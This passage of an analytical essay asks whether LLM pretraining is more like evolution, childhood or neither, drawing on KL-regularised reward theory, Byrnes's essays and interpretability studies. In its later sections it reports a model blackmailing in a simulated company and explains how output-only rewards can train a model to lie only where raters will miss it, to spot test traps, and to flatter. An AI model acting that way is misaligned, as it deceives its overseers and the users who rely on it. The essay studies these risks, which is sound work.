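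Pretraining should need far more data than a childhood does if it has to do two jobs. It would have to build the general competence that a child is born with or soon grows into, and also teach the things a child learns from other people, such as English, table manners and the capital of Mongolia.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel something similar in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that pretraining is an attempt to play the role of both childhood and evolution, though he doubted that it has a true human counterpart. He also gave a reason to think that evolution explains only part of why models need more data than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, and evolution may deserve much of the credit, because our ancestors needed good eyesight for many millions of years.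 But they did not need algebra or computer programming, and people still learn these from far fewer examples than models do, so Sutskever suspects that people have a better way of learning. If so, some of the extra text makes up for a weaker learning method rather than a missing evolutionary past.

Sutskever also thinks evolution may have an advantage over pretraining in decision-making. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage left him without emotions. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever takes this to suggest that evolution gave people emotions that signal how well or badly things are going. He thinks a model could perhaps get an equivalent from pretraining, but that this isn't obvious. One patient described from memory is weak evidence, but the case points to the same gap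 as Karpathy's list, and here the gap affects competence as well as kindness.

The evolved-prior reading also treats post-training as the counterpart of childhood, but people who compare pretraining with evolution do not always accept this. Amodei places both reinforcement learning and pretraining between evolution and human learning. In his view, developers use both to expose a model to a wide range of material so that it generalises, rather than to teach it every skill individually. He thinks human learning is more like what a model picks up from its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro compare training on human feedback to sexual selection, which is part of evolution. Karpathy's essay does compare an animal's learning to fine-tuning, but he told Patel that people use reinforcement learning mostly for physical skills such as throwing, not for solving problems.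 If these writers are right, rewarding a model after pretraining may be less like praising a child than the simple version of the reading implies.

### The literal sense of "prior"

In statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities a learner holds before seeing some evidence. To update it, the learner multiplies each probability by how strongly the evidence supports that possibility, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the usual form of reward training aims at exactly this kind of update, with the starting model as the prior.

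For a given prompt, the training looks for the probabilities π that make the following quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Here y is a possible reply, and each sum runs over all possible replies. π(y) is the probability that the model gives that reply after training, π₀(y) is the same probability for the starting model, and r(y) is the reply's reward. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The positive number β sets the size of the KL penalty, and so how much extra reward is needed to justify a given departure from the starting model.

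Without the penalty, the best solution is to put all the probability on whichever reply has the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because nobody wants a model that can write only one thing. With the penalty, the solution is different. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation. Setting the derivative for each reply to zero, while keeping the total probability at one, gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials of both sides turns this into

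π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(r(y)/β) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r(y)/β. The starting probability is the prior, and the exponential term serves as the evidence.

Suppose a user shows a model a weak poem, and the model might give a considerate, flattering or callous reply. The starting model is most likely to give the considerate reply, but the reward is slightly higher for flattery, as it might be if it came from people's ratings. With β = 1, the considerate reply gets a weight of 0.60 × e^0.8, or about 1.34. The flattering reply gets 0.30 × e, or about 0.82, and the callous reply's weight stays at 0.10. Dividing each weight by the total gives the first column of results below.

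| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Result, β = 1 | Result, β = 0.1 | Result from an even start, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Flattering | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Callous | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | nearly 0 | 0.17 |

With β = 1, the considerate reply remains the most likely even though flattery gets a higher reward. This is entirely due to the starting model, since the same reward would have made flattery the most likely if all three replies had started out equally likely. Once β falls below about 0.29, the penalty is too weak to preserve the considerate reply's lead, and flattery becomes more likely. The starting model still has some influence at β = 0.1, where flattery has a probability of 0.79, compared with 0.88 from an even start.

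The formula also implies that no reward can produce a reply that has zero probability under the starting model. A reply with a starting probability of one in a billion needs a reward advantage of nearly 21 times β to become as likely as one that was almost certain at the start.

Real training only approximates this solution. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most practical methods include a KL term, but its strength needs careful tuning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. Stopping early also keeps the model near its starting point, but how much of that starting point survives in practice has to be measured.

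The penalty also complicates the idea that pretraining gives a model knowledge but no rewards. Korbak and colleagues show that one can fold the penalty into the reward, which becomes r(y) + β(log π₀(y) − log π(y)). A reply then gets a lower reward if the model being trained assigns it a higher probability than the starting model did. The starting model therefore helps determine the reward, a little as a newborn's innate drives do. But hunger makes eating rewarding, whereas this term rewards staying close to the starting model, whether that model's replies were kind or cruel. The term also applies only during this training.

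The derivation does not depend on where π₀ came from. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same exponential form to statistical physics and control theory, and remarks that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. If the starting probabilities are all equal, as in the last column of the table, *Advantage Matching* (2026) identifies the result as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an established method that requires no pretraining. In the standard recipe, developers usually train the base model on example answers before the rewards begin, so π₀ is the resulting model rather than the base model.

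The formula therefore shows that pretraining acts as a prior, but not that this prior resembles an evolved one. A ten-year-old who changes schools also brings a prior in this sense, and she learned much of it from her family.

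## The case that pretraining is like neither

Byrnes thinks that neither childhood nor evolution does roughly the same job as pretraining, which would undermine comparisons with either. In *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 essay on why he expects future AI to be hard to make safe, he writes that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior", and that nothing in a brain works this way.

### How a prediction becomes an action

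Suppose a text contains the word "cat" and the model has just processed the "c". (Real models predict tokens, but letters work the same way here.) The next letter is "a", so the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make "a" slightly more probable in that context. So far, the model has only recorded an observation about what somebody wrote. But when a person later uses the model to produce text, a program picks each letter according to those same probabilities, so "a" also appears more often in the output, without a further step to turn the prediction into an action.

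In a brain, predicting a word is separate from saying it. A girl who knows her grandmother's favourite story can predict the next word, but her prediction is about the sounds she will hear. To say the word, she has to send commands to her larynx and mouth. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an imagined dialogue from 2026 about artificial superintelligence, Byrnes points out that there is no straightforward way to translate such a prediction into those commands. The girl also needs a reason to speak. Byrnes holds that people imitate because they want to, and that this desire always stems from the brain's rewards, which would explain why children copy some people and not others.

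Byrnes allows the wanting to be unconscious and indirect, which makes his claim hard to test. People who move to a new city often pick up the accent without meaning to, and he would have to say that something in them wanted it. But hearing somebody else's sentence doesn't make the listener say it, and that is enough for the contrast with pretraining. This is true even under active inference, a theory in neuroscience that the brain moves the body by predicting the sensations the movement will cause, because those predictions are about one's own body.

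Byrnes has also imagined raising a pure predictor like a child. Engineers put a camera and microphone in a loving household and train a network to predict what they will record next. The mother says "How are", and the network continues "you doing, my sweet child?", because that is what she usually says. A real child would eventually answer her. Byrnes thinks a child would learn to hold a conversation even if she had never met anyone except her mother, whereas the network would have no examples of a reply to learn from.

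A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, whereas the network would produce those words when the people in its recordings tend to say them. If the engineers gave the network an internal hunger signal, training would teach it to ignore the signal, because it wouldn't help predict the video.

Language models can converse because their text includes both sides of a great many conversations.

### Ahmed in the ice-cream queue

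In another of Byrnes's examples, someone with no social drives watches Ahmed stand in a queue. She learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes and that nobody minds. Byrnes calls this "100% 'is', 0% 'ought'". She will join the queue if she already likes ice cream, but watching Ahmed gives her no new reason to. Understanding what he wants doesn't give her one either, since hunters also work out what their prey wants. Most people react differently because they have social drives, including one Byrnes calls Approval Reward. They may feel sorry for Ahmed, or decide that the ice-cream window is for losers and stay away.

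A model pretrained on many descriptions of queues writes characters who join the queue because the characters in its text did. It resembles neither observer, since it doesn't like ice cream or want to fit in. Byrnes adds that humanlike desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride" because they underlie the behaviour that the model reproduces.

Models resemble people imperfectly. Byrnes mentions jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety training, and the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made in 2023. Much of the training text is also fiction or raw data rather than a record of how people behaved.

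### How much of a model comes from imitation

All this matters more if, as Byrnes thinks, later rewards supply little of what a finished model can do. He says that when a current model produces something skilful, 99 per cent of the explanation is that a person would have written it in similar circumstances, and 1 per cent is post-training. His example is a difficult mathematical proof, and he admits the figures are somewhat made up.

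We can compare the stages by counting how many times each one doubles the chance of a correct proof. A stage that raises the chance from p to q contributes log₂(q/p) bits, with one bit per doubling. Pretraining raises the chance from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻³, so it contributes log₂(10⁴⁷), or about 156 bits.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof afterwards | Bits contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
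| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| Training on checkable tasks | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining accounts for 156 of about 164 bits, or 95 per cent, a little under the 99 per cent Byrnes states. His starting chance is far too high, and a lower one would close the gap. GPT-3 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so a random network would produce any particular proof of 1,000 tokens about once in 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ attempts. From that starting point, pretraining's share would be above 99.9 per cent. But a model that had learned to write grammatical English and knew no mathematics would already have gained most of those bits. The count mainly reflects how unlikely a random network is to produce any sensible text, so it is a poor guide to which stage made the difference between a failed proof and a correct one.

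The result also depends on the length of the task. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, a post from July 2026, Byrnes discusses a problem that takes 20 correct steps. If a base model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time and reward training raises this to 95 per cent, the chance of getting all 20 right rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 36 per cent. Byrnes reasonably denies that the rewards have created a new way of solving the problem, but the gain is 65 bits, compared with 8 bits for all of post-training in his invented example.

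A commenter on the post objected that some bits matter more than others. Many of pretraining's bits record facts such as which pastry a bakery is known for, while a model's goals and general way of reasoning might take few bits and matter far more for safety. Byrnes mostly agreed, but he maintained that pretraining has some bearing on goals.

Byrnes's claim about the amount of information is better supported. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the upper limit in pretraining at about 16 bits per token, whereas a reward for a checkable task may yield a single bit after thousands or even millions of tokens. Millidge (2026) therefore calls the success of reward training puzzling in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. Developers are still paying for more of it. Reinforcement learning took about 5 per cent of DeepSeek R1's processor-hours, and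 Byrnes quotes a guess of 20 per cent for more recent models. He accepts that companies get something valuable for the money, because a small change to the model makes it much better at what they care about.

Byrnes also argues that reward training has not changed models as much as years of learning change a mathematician. Her notes would have been unreadable to her as a teenager in her first number theory class, he says, whereas people can still follow the reasoning that models write down before they answer. Another commenter replied that experts often reach an idea through hunches they cannot put into words and then write it up in ordinary language, so readable notes are weak evidence about the thinking behind them.

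### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In the July discussion, Byrnes contrasted language models with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. He said language models learn what people have already worked out, and rewards then adjust that knowledge slightly. He thought mathematicians could quickly understand a model's results using concepts they already had, much as they would learn a stranger's name.

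He mainly had in mind a May 2026 result in which an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. According to Quanta Magazine, the disproof was innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field, and human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

That autumn's results fit his description less well. In October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the codes she might have expected, and called it "alien craziness". She still suspected there might be a proof using a more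 natural code. Aaronson thought that humans had so far understood almost none of the released proofs.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results and describes most of the rest as general proofs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the following month Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code.

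These results count against Byrnes's view that language models stay close to what people have already written. Moshkovitz was reacting on the first night to a paper she found horribly written, so some of the strangeness may come from the writing, but bad writing can hardly explain a new code.

It is much less clear whether these results also count against Byrnes's claim that most ability comes from imitation. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation per result, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, but does not explain how the company trained the model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the ability came from pretraining and how much from rewards. Mathematicians also invent codes, and a good enough imitation of a mathematician should sometimes do the same. A commenter on Byrnes's February dialogue had similarly argued that because people invented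 writing, a model incapable of such inventions would be a bad imitation of people. If the commenter is right, Byrnes may be correct that most ability comes from imitation but wrong about the limits of that ability.

Smaller experiments test more directly how much of a model's ability comes from pretraining and how much from reward training. Byrnes has cited papers suggesting that rewards add less than they appear to, and the best-known finding of this kind is that a base model allowed enough attempts at each problem solves more problems than its reward-trained version. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) revisited this kind of test in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* and found that rewards can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The claim that reward training only selects abilities the base model already had is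 therefore too strong.

Pretraining turns observations into behaviour in a way that neither children nor evolution does. That would still be true if training on rewards came to shape more of the finished model, though pretraining would then shape less of it.

### A library rather than a learner

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject both comparisons for a different reason. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that a large model is not best understood as a learner. They class it with writing, print and library catalogues, which give people access to information that others have gathered, and with markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganise it. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, losing nearly all the detail, and a model does something similar with text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for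 help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the people whose ratings trained the chatbot. They class the chatbot's apparent personality with characters such as Anansi and Peter Rabbit, which make information easier to pass on.

On this view, asking whether pretraining is more like childhood or evolution is a bit like asking the same about printing an encyclopaedia. Farrell and colleagues think culture depends on people who can act in a changing world, revise their beliefs and set themselves new goals, because imitation would be pointless if nobody came up with anything new. Farrell and Shalizi repeat the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

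This view easily explains the historical models. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, gives answers that condemn interracial marriage, but on this view it disapproves no more than a shelf of old newspapers does. The cultural reading predicts the same answers, so we can't use them to tell whether talkie is more like a person brought up in 1930 or an archive of 1930.

Newer results weaken other parts of the argument. Farrell and colleagues expected models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their text or entirely new, but a model has since proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which no library catalogue has done. They could reply that markets also produce outcomes that none of the participants worked out. Even without the new results, showing that a model transmits culture wouldn't show that it has no motives. A schoolteacher passes on information that other people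 gathered, and she has motives of her own.

The comparison to a library suits a base model better than a finished assistant, because a base model has no particular task, while developers reward an assistant for completing tasks. Karpathy also describes models as products of human text, but calling them "ghosts" suggests that something of the people who wrote the text survives in them.

### Motives or knowledge of motives

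Farrell and colleagues see no goals in these models, while Byrnes thinks pretraining can supply them. In the July discussion, he gave the example of a base model that continues "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. He called this goal-like, though not yet a true goal. If developers connect the model to tools, the same kind of continuation can operate a thermostat, for example, so the system acts to get warm. Byrnes would call that genuine goal-seeking, and it would come from text written by people who dislike being cold.

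A sceptic could answer that the model has learned what cold people do but has no interest in warmth. Looking inside a model might help to settle this. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, each with a character who feels that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity on these stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed patterns that also occurred in neutral text. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each emotion, which is a pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion.

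The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its wording. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. The "terrified" vector is more strongly active when the dose is 8,000 milligrams than when it is 1,000, although the rest of the message is the same.

The researchers then tested whether the patterns affect the model's choices. They offered it 64 activities in pairs and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then added an emotion vector to the model's activations while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them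 by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity rated 212 points above another would be chosen over it about 77 per cent of the time, and one rated 303 points below would be chosen about 15 per cent of the time. Across the 35 vectors tested, the size of the effect correlated closely with how well each pattern had predicted the model's choices beforehand (r = 0.85).

Other interventions changed what the model did as well as what it said it preferred. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) highlight an experiment set in a simulated company, where Claude used blackmail in 22 per cent of trials. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and suppressed "calm", the rate rose to 72 per cent. Steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero.

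The researchers derived the vectors from stories about invented characters, then used them to change what Claude chose for itself. A person can understand that Ahmed is desperate without being desperate, but Claude seems to use much the same pattern to represent a character's desperation and to produce desperate conduct. We would expect this from Byrnes's account of pretraining. However, the model does keep track of whose emotion is relevant. When a user was frightened or angry, the patterns at the start of Claude's reply were only weakly correlated with those at the end of the user's message (r = 0.11), and the "loving" pattern rose in every case tested.

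Goldenberg and Gross think the study found only representations of emotion concepts. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. The model performs the same fixed sequence of computations for every token, whatever emotion it is representing. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise says the best evidence concerns emotion concepts rather than complete emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude feels anything. They also found that the patterns follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, with no sign of a lasting mood, whereas a child's hunger lasts until she eats. The model can, however, look back at earlier text to keep track of a mood.

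The rise in blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent is a large change in conduct, and conduct is what counts if "values" means steady tendencies. Someone worried about blackmail may not care whether the model's attention narrows. But the experiment cannot distinguish an agent's motive from an author's decision. A novelist who makes a character more desperate will probably have him commit more blackmail, though the novelist gains nothing from it. If the Assistant is a character that the model writes, as Marks and colleagues suggest, strengthening the "desperate" pattern would produce the same numbers even if the model itself wanted nothing.

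It is also unclear how much of this comes from pretraining. Sofroniew and colleagues think the representations began in pretraining, because predicting what a frustrated customer will write next requires some grasp of frustration. But Sonnet 4.5 had also been post-trained, and its low rating for defrauding elderly people may come more from that than from the pretraining corpus.

Byrnes thinks it was reasonable to take the kindness of models such as Claude at face value, at least before developers began training heavily on checkable tasks, whether the motives belong to the model or only to its character. His reason is that kind behaviour in human writing does not usually turn out to be the first step of a ruthless scheme, and a model that imitates human writing should inherit that pattern. The commenter who brought up the bakery was less reassured, because the corpus probably also contains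 sociopaths' notebooks and stories about aliens written to be strange, and rewards for success could draw on those too.

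## What each reading predicts when empathy or approval rewards are added later

Most people are kind partly because other people's feelings affect their own. Developers could try to give a model something similar by adding an empathy or approval reward after pretraining, and the three readings predict different results. The rewards available to developers are much cruder than the human drives they are modeled on, so some failures would have little to do with pretraining.

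### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In his 2025 essay *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the rewards from his hypothetical social circuit by whether we regard the other person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether they are thinking about us. A friend who is thinking about something else can trigger Sympathy Reward, and one who is thinking about us can trigger Approval Reward. The signs flip for enemies, so we enjoy their misery and enjoy provoking them. Byrnes would leave the enemy versions out of an AI.

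Sympathy Reward makes a friend's distress unpleasant for a person, which gives them a good reason to help. But they can also stop the unpleasantness by looking away, or by deciding that the friend is fine, unimportant, or no longer a friend. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep their attention on a suffering friend than that they sometimes don't. He thinks Approval Reward is part of the explanation, because people enjoy picturing themselves as compassionate.

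Byrnes also relies on Approval Reward to restrain sympathy. Someone who badly wants other people's misery to end has a motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy neighbour's drink. Most people wouldn't, and Byrnes thinks this is largely because they care what the neighbour and everyone else would think. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he suggests that a powerful AI with Sympathy Reward alone might strap everybody to tables and put them on heroin drips.

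Both drives respond to thoughts as well as to events. If a woman realises that a puzzling remark her boss made an hour ago was a compliment, she feels pleased, although nothing around her has changed. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why a brain would need this ability. The genome can build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for one that someone only knows is under the bed. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would soon learn to shut their eyes. He therefore proposes that the brain generalises before it issues the reward, so that thinking about the hidden spider is similar enough to seeing one to trigger a real punishment. A learner without this feature might avoid hidden spiders for a while, because they resemble visible ones, but would eventually learn that they carry no penalty.

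Approval Reward works the same way with an imagined audience. A boy whose friends like baggy jeans gets a small reward when he pictures them seeing him in a pair, and Byrnes identifies this feeling with pride. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day. Approval Reward would also explain why people often keep to a norm when nobody could find out. Telling a lie still causes some discomfort when you know it's safe, just as sitting on a sealed box with a spider inside is uncomfortable even when you know the spider can't escape.

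Byrnes's theory of Approval Reward may explain too much. He thinks the drive even helps people save up for a car, because they feel proud of the plan long before they have the money. One reader objected that a drive this flexible could account for a very wide range of behavior, and that it was unclear how to test the theory against alternatives. The objection is fair, but the comparison with models needs only the theory's modest claim that people can feel good or bad about what others would think even when nobody is watching.

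### Rewards that depend only on the output

Standard approval training has no counterpart to this, because a language model's internal computation affects its score only through the text it produces. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist", meaning that they depend only on visible behavior and the state of the world. Almost all the rewards AI researchers use are of this kind, though they have built a few exceptions, such as curiosity rewards.

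In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025), Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying based only on a model's outputs is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an honest answer scores 6, a lie the raters miss scores 8, and a lie they catch scores 0. The raters catch 90 per cent of lies on easy questions and 10 per cent on hard ones, and the model gets equal numbers of each. A model that always tells the truth averages 6, and one that always lies averages 4. A model that lies only on the hard questions averages 6.6, so training favours it. Training would favour honesty if the raters caught more than a quarter of lies on every kind of question. The argument therefore requires that lies usually succeed on some questions and that the model can recognise those questions. Both seem likely once the questions are too hard for the raters.

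Developers can set traps by giving a model chances to cheat that look safe but aren't. Byrnes thinks this mainly teaches it to recognise traps. Similarly, a prisoner who has been caught and punished for several escape attempts will still leave if a riot opens the gate. Byrnes also suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because how a speaker comes across immediately affects the listener.

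Byrnes gives three reasons why approval training has not so far produced chatbots that want to launch coups. He says that it adds little to what a model can do, that developers limit how far it can change the model, and that it tends to reward short-term results, which gives a model little reason to make long plans. He also accepts that giving a reward access to a learner's thoughts is not enough on its own, because some rewards with that access would fail in the same way as output-only ones.

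Today's models already behave in some ways as if they had Approval Reward. Byrnes attributes this to imitation, since the people who wrote the training text had this drive and it shaped what they wrote. Some researchers find this behavior encouraging, while others think it is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to fully general AI. If his explanation is right, a model may act as if it wanted approval before it has received any reward, so researchers experimenting with approval-style rewards would have to test the base model first.

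### An adult's concepts without a child's drives

The cultural-learning reading predicts that empathy or approval rewards will work quickly, because the model has already learned what kindness is from pretraining. Parents who tell a two-year-old to be nice to her sister have to explain many times that this covers sharing toys and not pulling hair. A pretrained model can already write that explanation, so the reward only has to make a familiar kind of conduct more likely.

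We should also expect the reward's effects to follow human concepts. If developers reward a model for comforting bereaved customers, it should become gentler with a student who has failed an exam, because people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. The effects should also depend heavily on the corpus. A model trained only on text from before 1931 might respond to a reward for considerate advice by tactfully telling a married woman to stay at home.

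*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* gives a reason to expect even more. It proposes that people constantly simulate one another in social situations, and that a good enough simulation already includes a weak drive to satisfy the other person's preferences. If so, an AI that simulated people well would need little more to care about them. The essay's evidence includes the pleasure people get from pleasing a stranger or dancing with others. But those people also have innate drives, so the evidence doesn't show that simulation would be enough without such drives.

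A pretrained model had no drives to help it choose whose manners to adopt, so it learned everyone's, including those of courtiers, salesmen and con artists, who are all good at winning approval. An approval-style reward can't easily favour honest ways of winning approval over dishonest ones. The cultural reading therefore predicts that developers will quickly make a model pleasant, but will find it much harder to make it pleasant only in the ways they intended. An empathy-style reward should do somewhat better, because a swindle leaves its victim worse off. But developers would have to measure how the victim fares afterwards, since the victim may be happy while the swindle is going on.

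### The same upbringing for different newborns

On the evolved-prior reading, the base model is like a newborn and the reward is like its upbringing. Two children raised alike can still differ in how willingly they share, so the same empathy or approval reward should produce different results on different base models.

Some values should also be easier to instil than others. Many psychologists think people learn to fear snakes more readily than electric sockets, although sockets are the greater danger in most homes. The equivalent in a model would be two values that its pretraining text covers equally well and raters judge equally reliably, but one of which takes far more training to instil.

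The comparison with a child only partly fits, because a father's praise rewards his son only if something in the boy's brain makes praise pleasant, whereas a training reward changes a model's parameters directly. An approval reward therefore replaces both the praise and the innate drive that makes praise work. Pretraining would have to supply only the rest of the endowment, meaning the model's abilities and its leanings towards some kinds of conduct. An approval reward could therefore succeed even if the base model had nothing like a social drive, so its success would not show that pretraining had supplied one.

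An endowment should also be hard to train away. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which language models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies from pretraining, an effect known as alignment elasticity. But adults also fall back on the habits they grew up with, so the cultural reading can explain this just as well.

### Selecting from what people wrote

If pretraining has no counterpart in a child's development, predictions have to come from how the training works. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* gives a simple version, which divides a base model's conduct into three kinds: niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn to treachery given the chance, and everything else, including grumpy and incoherent behaviour. Approval training removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour. It doesn't change the ratio of lasting to treacherous niceness, because both produce the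 same answers during training.

Suppose the base model's conduct is 57 per cent lastingly nice, 3 per cent treacherously nice and 40 per cent grumpy or incoherent. If approval training cuts the grumpy or incoherent share to 5 per cent, lasting niceness rises to about 90 per cent and treacherous niceness to nearly 5. The model is far more pleasant but also somewhat more likely to be treacherous. The ratio of lasting to treacherous niceness is still 19 to 1, and it comes entirely from the pretraining text. Reward training with a KL penalty would also preserve this ratio, provided that both kinds of niceness earn equal rewards.

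Light reward should therefore bring out humanlike conduct, much as the cultural reading predicts. Heavy reward is different because small differences in score begin to matter. Byrnes expects heavy training on tasks with automatic checks to favour treachery, since cheating sometimes passes the check. He describes this as an exchange rate, with developers accepting more treachery to gain competence. Better tests should reduce the treachery that comes with each gain, but he doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

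His *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026) extends the idea to other rewards. Imitation gives a model human vices, approval from people teaches it to flatter them, and approval from another language model teaches it to trick that model. Automatic checks make it ruthlessly literal. As a rule of thumb, more of any one kind of training produces more of its characteristic fault.

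Byrnes's list doesn't include an empathy-style reward, but the same reasoning can be applied to one. If the reward increases with a user's measured mood, heavy training should favour whatever raises the measurement, including cheerful falsehoods. If the model can influence which conversations continue, it might also learn to cut short those with people who stay sad whatever it writes, much as a person might look away from a suffering friend.

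A model's flattery may itself imitate something human. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that sycophantic models resemble people who have just fallen in love, because a model asked for synonyms of an invented word for sycophancy offered "smitten" and "head-over-heels". Another commenter rightly called this evidence fairly weak. But the suggestion illustrates a real difficulty, because an undesirable result can come from a human pattern that the reward selected or from a new pattern that the reward created. Editing the corpus might help in the first case, but it would do little if the model had learned a new way to exploit the reward.

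It is also hard to say how much reward counts as heavy. In the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, a commenter pointed out that nobody has a reasonable bound on how quickly later rewards dilute a model's niceness. Byrnes replied that he couldn't derive one from first principles either, though there is now some evidence from experience.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study a related question, which is when training will favour reasoning about how to get reward over habits that earn reward without it. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided that the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the diversity required by about the same factor. A good starting point, where reward-seeking is rare, would therefore delay the change but not prevent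 it. Nobody can calculate a safe amount of training from this result, because the factor is unknown for real models.

### Five tests

The table sets out what each reading predicts for an approval-style or empathy-style reward that depends only on the output.

| Test | Cultural learning | Evolved prior | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward on different base models that share a corpus | Similar results | Different results, with some values easier to instil in one model than in another | Similar results under light reward; under heavy reward, each model may find its own way to score |
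| Same reward on different corpora | Different results, in line with each corpus's ideas of kindness and good manners | Different results, mainly in how easily each value takes hold | Different results under light reward, converging under heavy reward |
| Reward during pretraining or after it | Early reward lasts longer, because it affects what the model takes from the text | Early reward lasts longer, because it becomes part of the endowment | Early reward has no special staying power, and the latest training matters most |
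| Light or heavy reward | Light reward is enough, and more adds little | Change is gradual, and faster for some values than for others | Light reward selects humanlike conduct; heavy reward replaces it with whatever scores well |
| Conduct when unobserved | Much the same as when observed, with humanlike lapses | Drifts back towards the base model's tendencies | Much the same after light reward; increasingly different after heavy reward |

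Comparing corpora will probably show that the text matters, which every reading predicts. The cultural and evolved-prior readings overlap closely here. *Alignment Pretraining* defines an "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when it plays a particular character. When that character is an AI, descriptions of AI systems in the pretraining text shape the distribution, so the term describes a prior whose contents come from culture.

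A more informative experiment would remove most of the text about one topic, for example forgiveness, from the corpus, train the model with the reward, and then supply the missing text. The cultural reading predicts that the model would catch up, since people can learn about unfamiliar customs as adults. The endowment reading predicts that forgiveness would remain unusually hard for the model to learn.

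Researchers can't isolate the effect of the base model by comparing Llama with Qwen, because the two were trained on different text. They would need models trained on the same text that differ in some other way, such as size or random starting parameters. If the same reward gave clearly different results on these models, that would support the evolved-prior reading. Similar results would be less informative, because someone who thinks the whole endowment comes from the text would also expect them.

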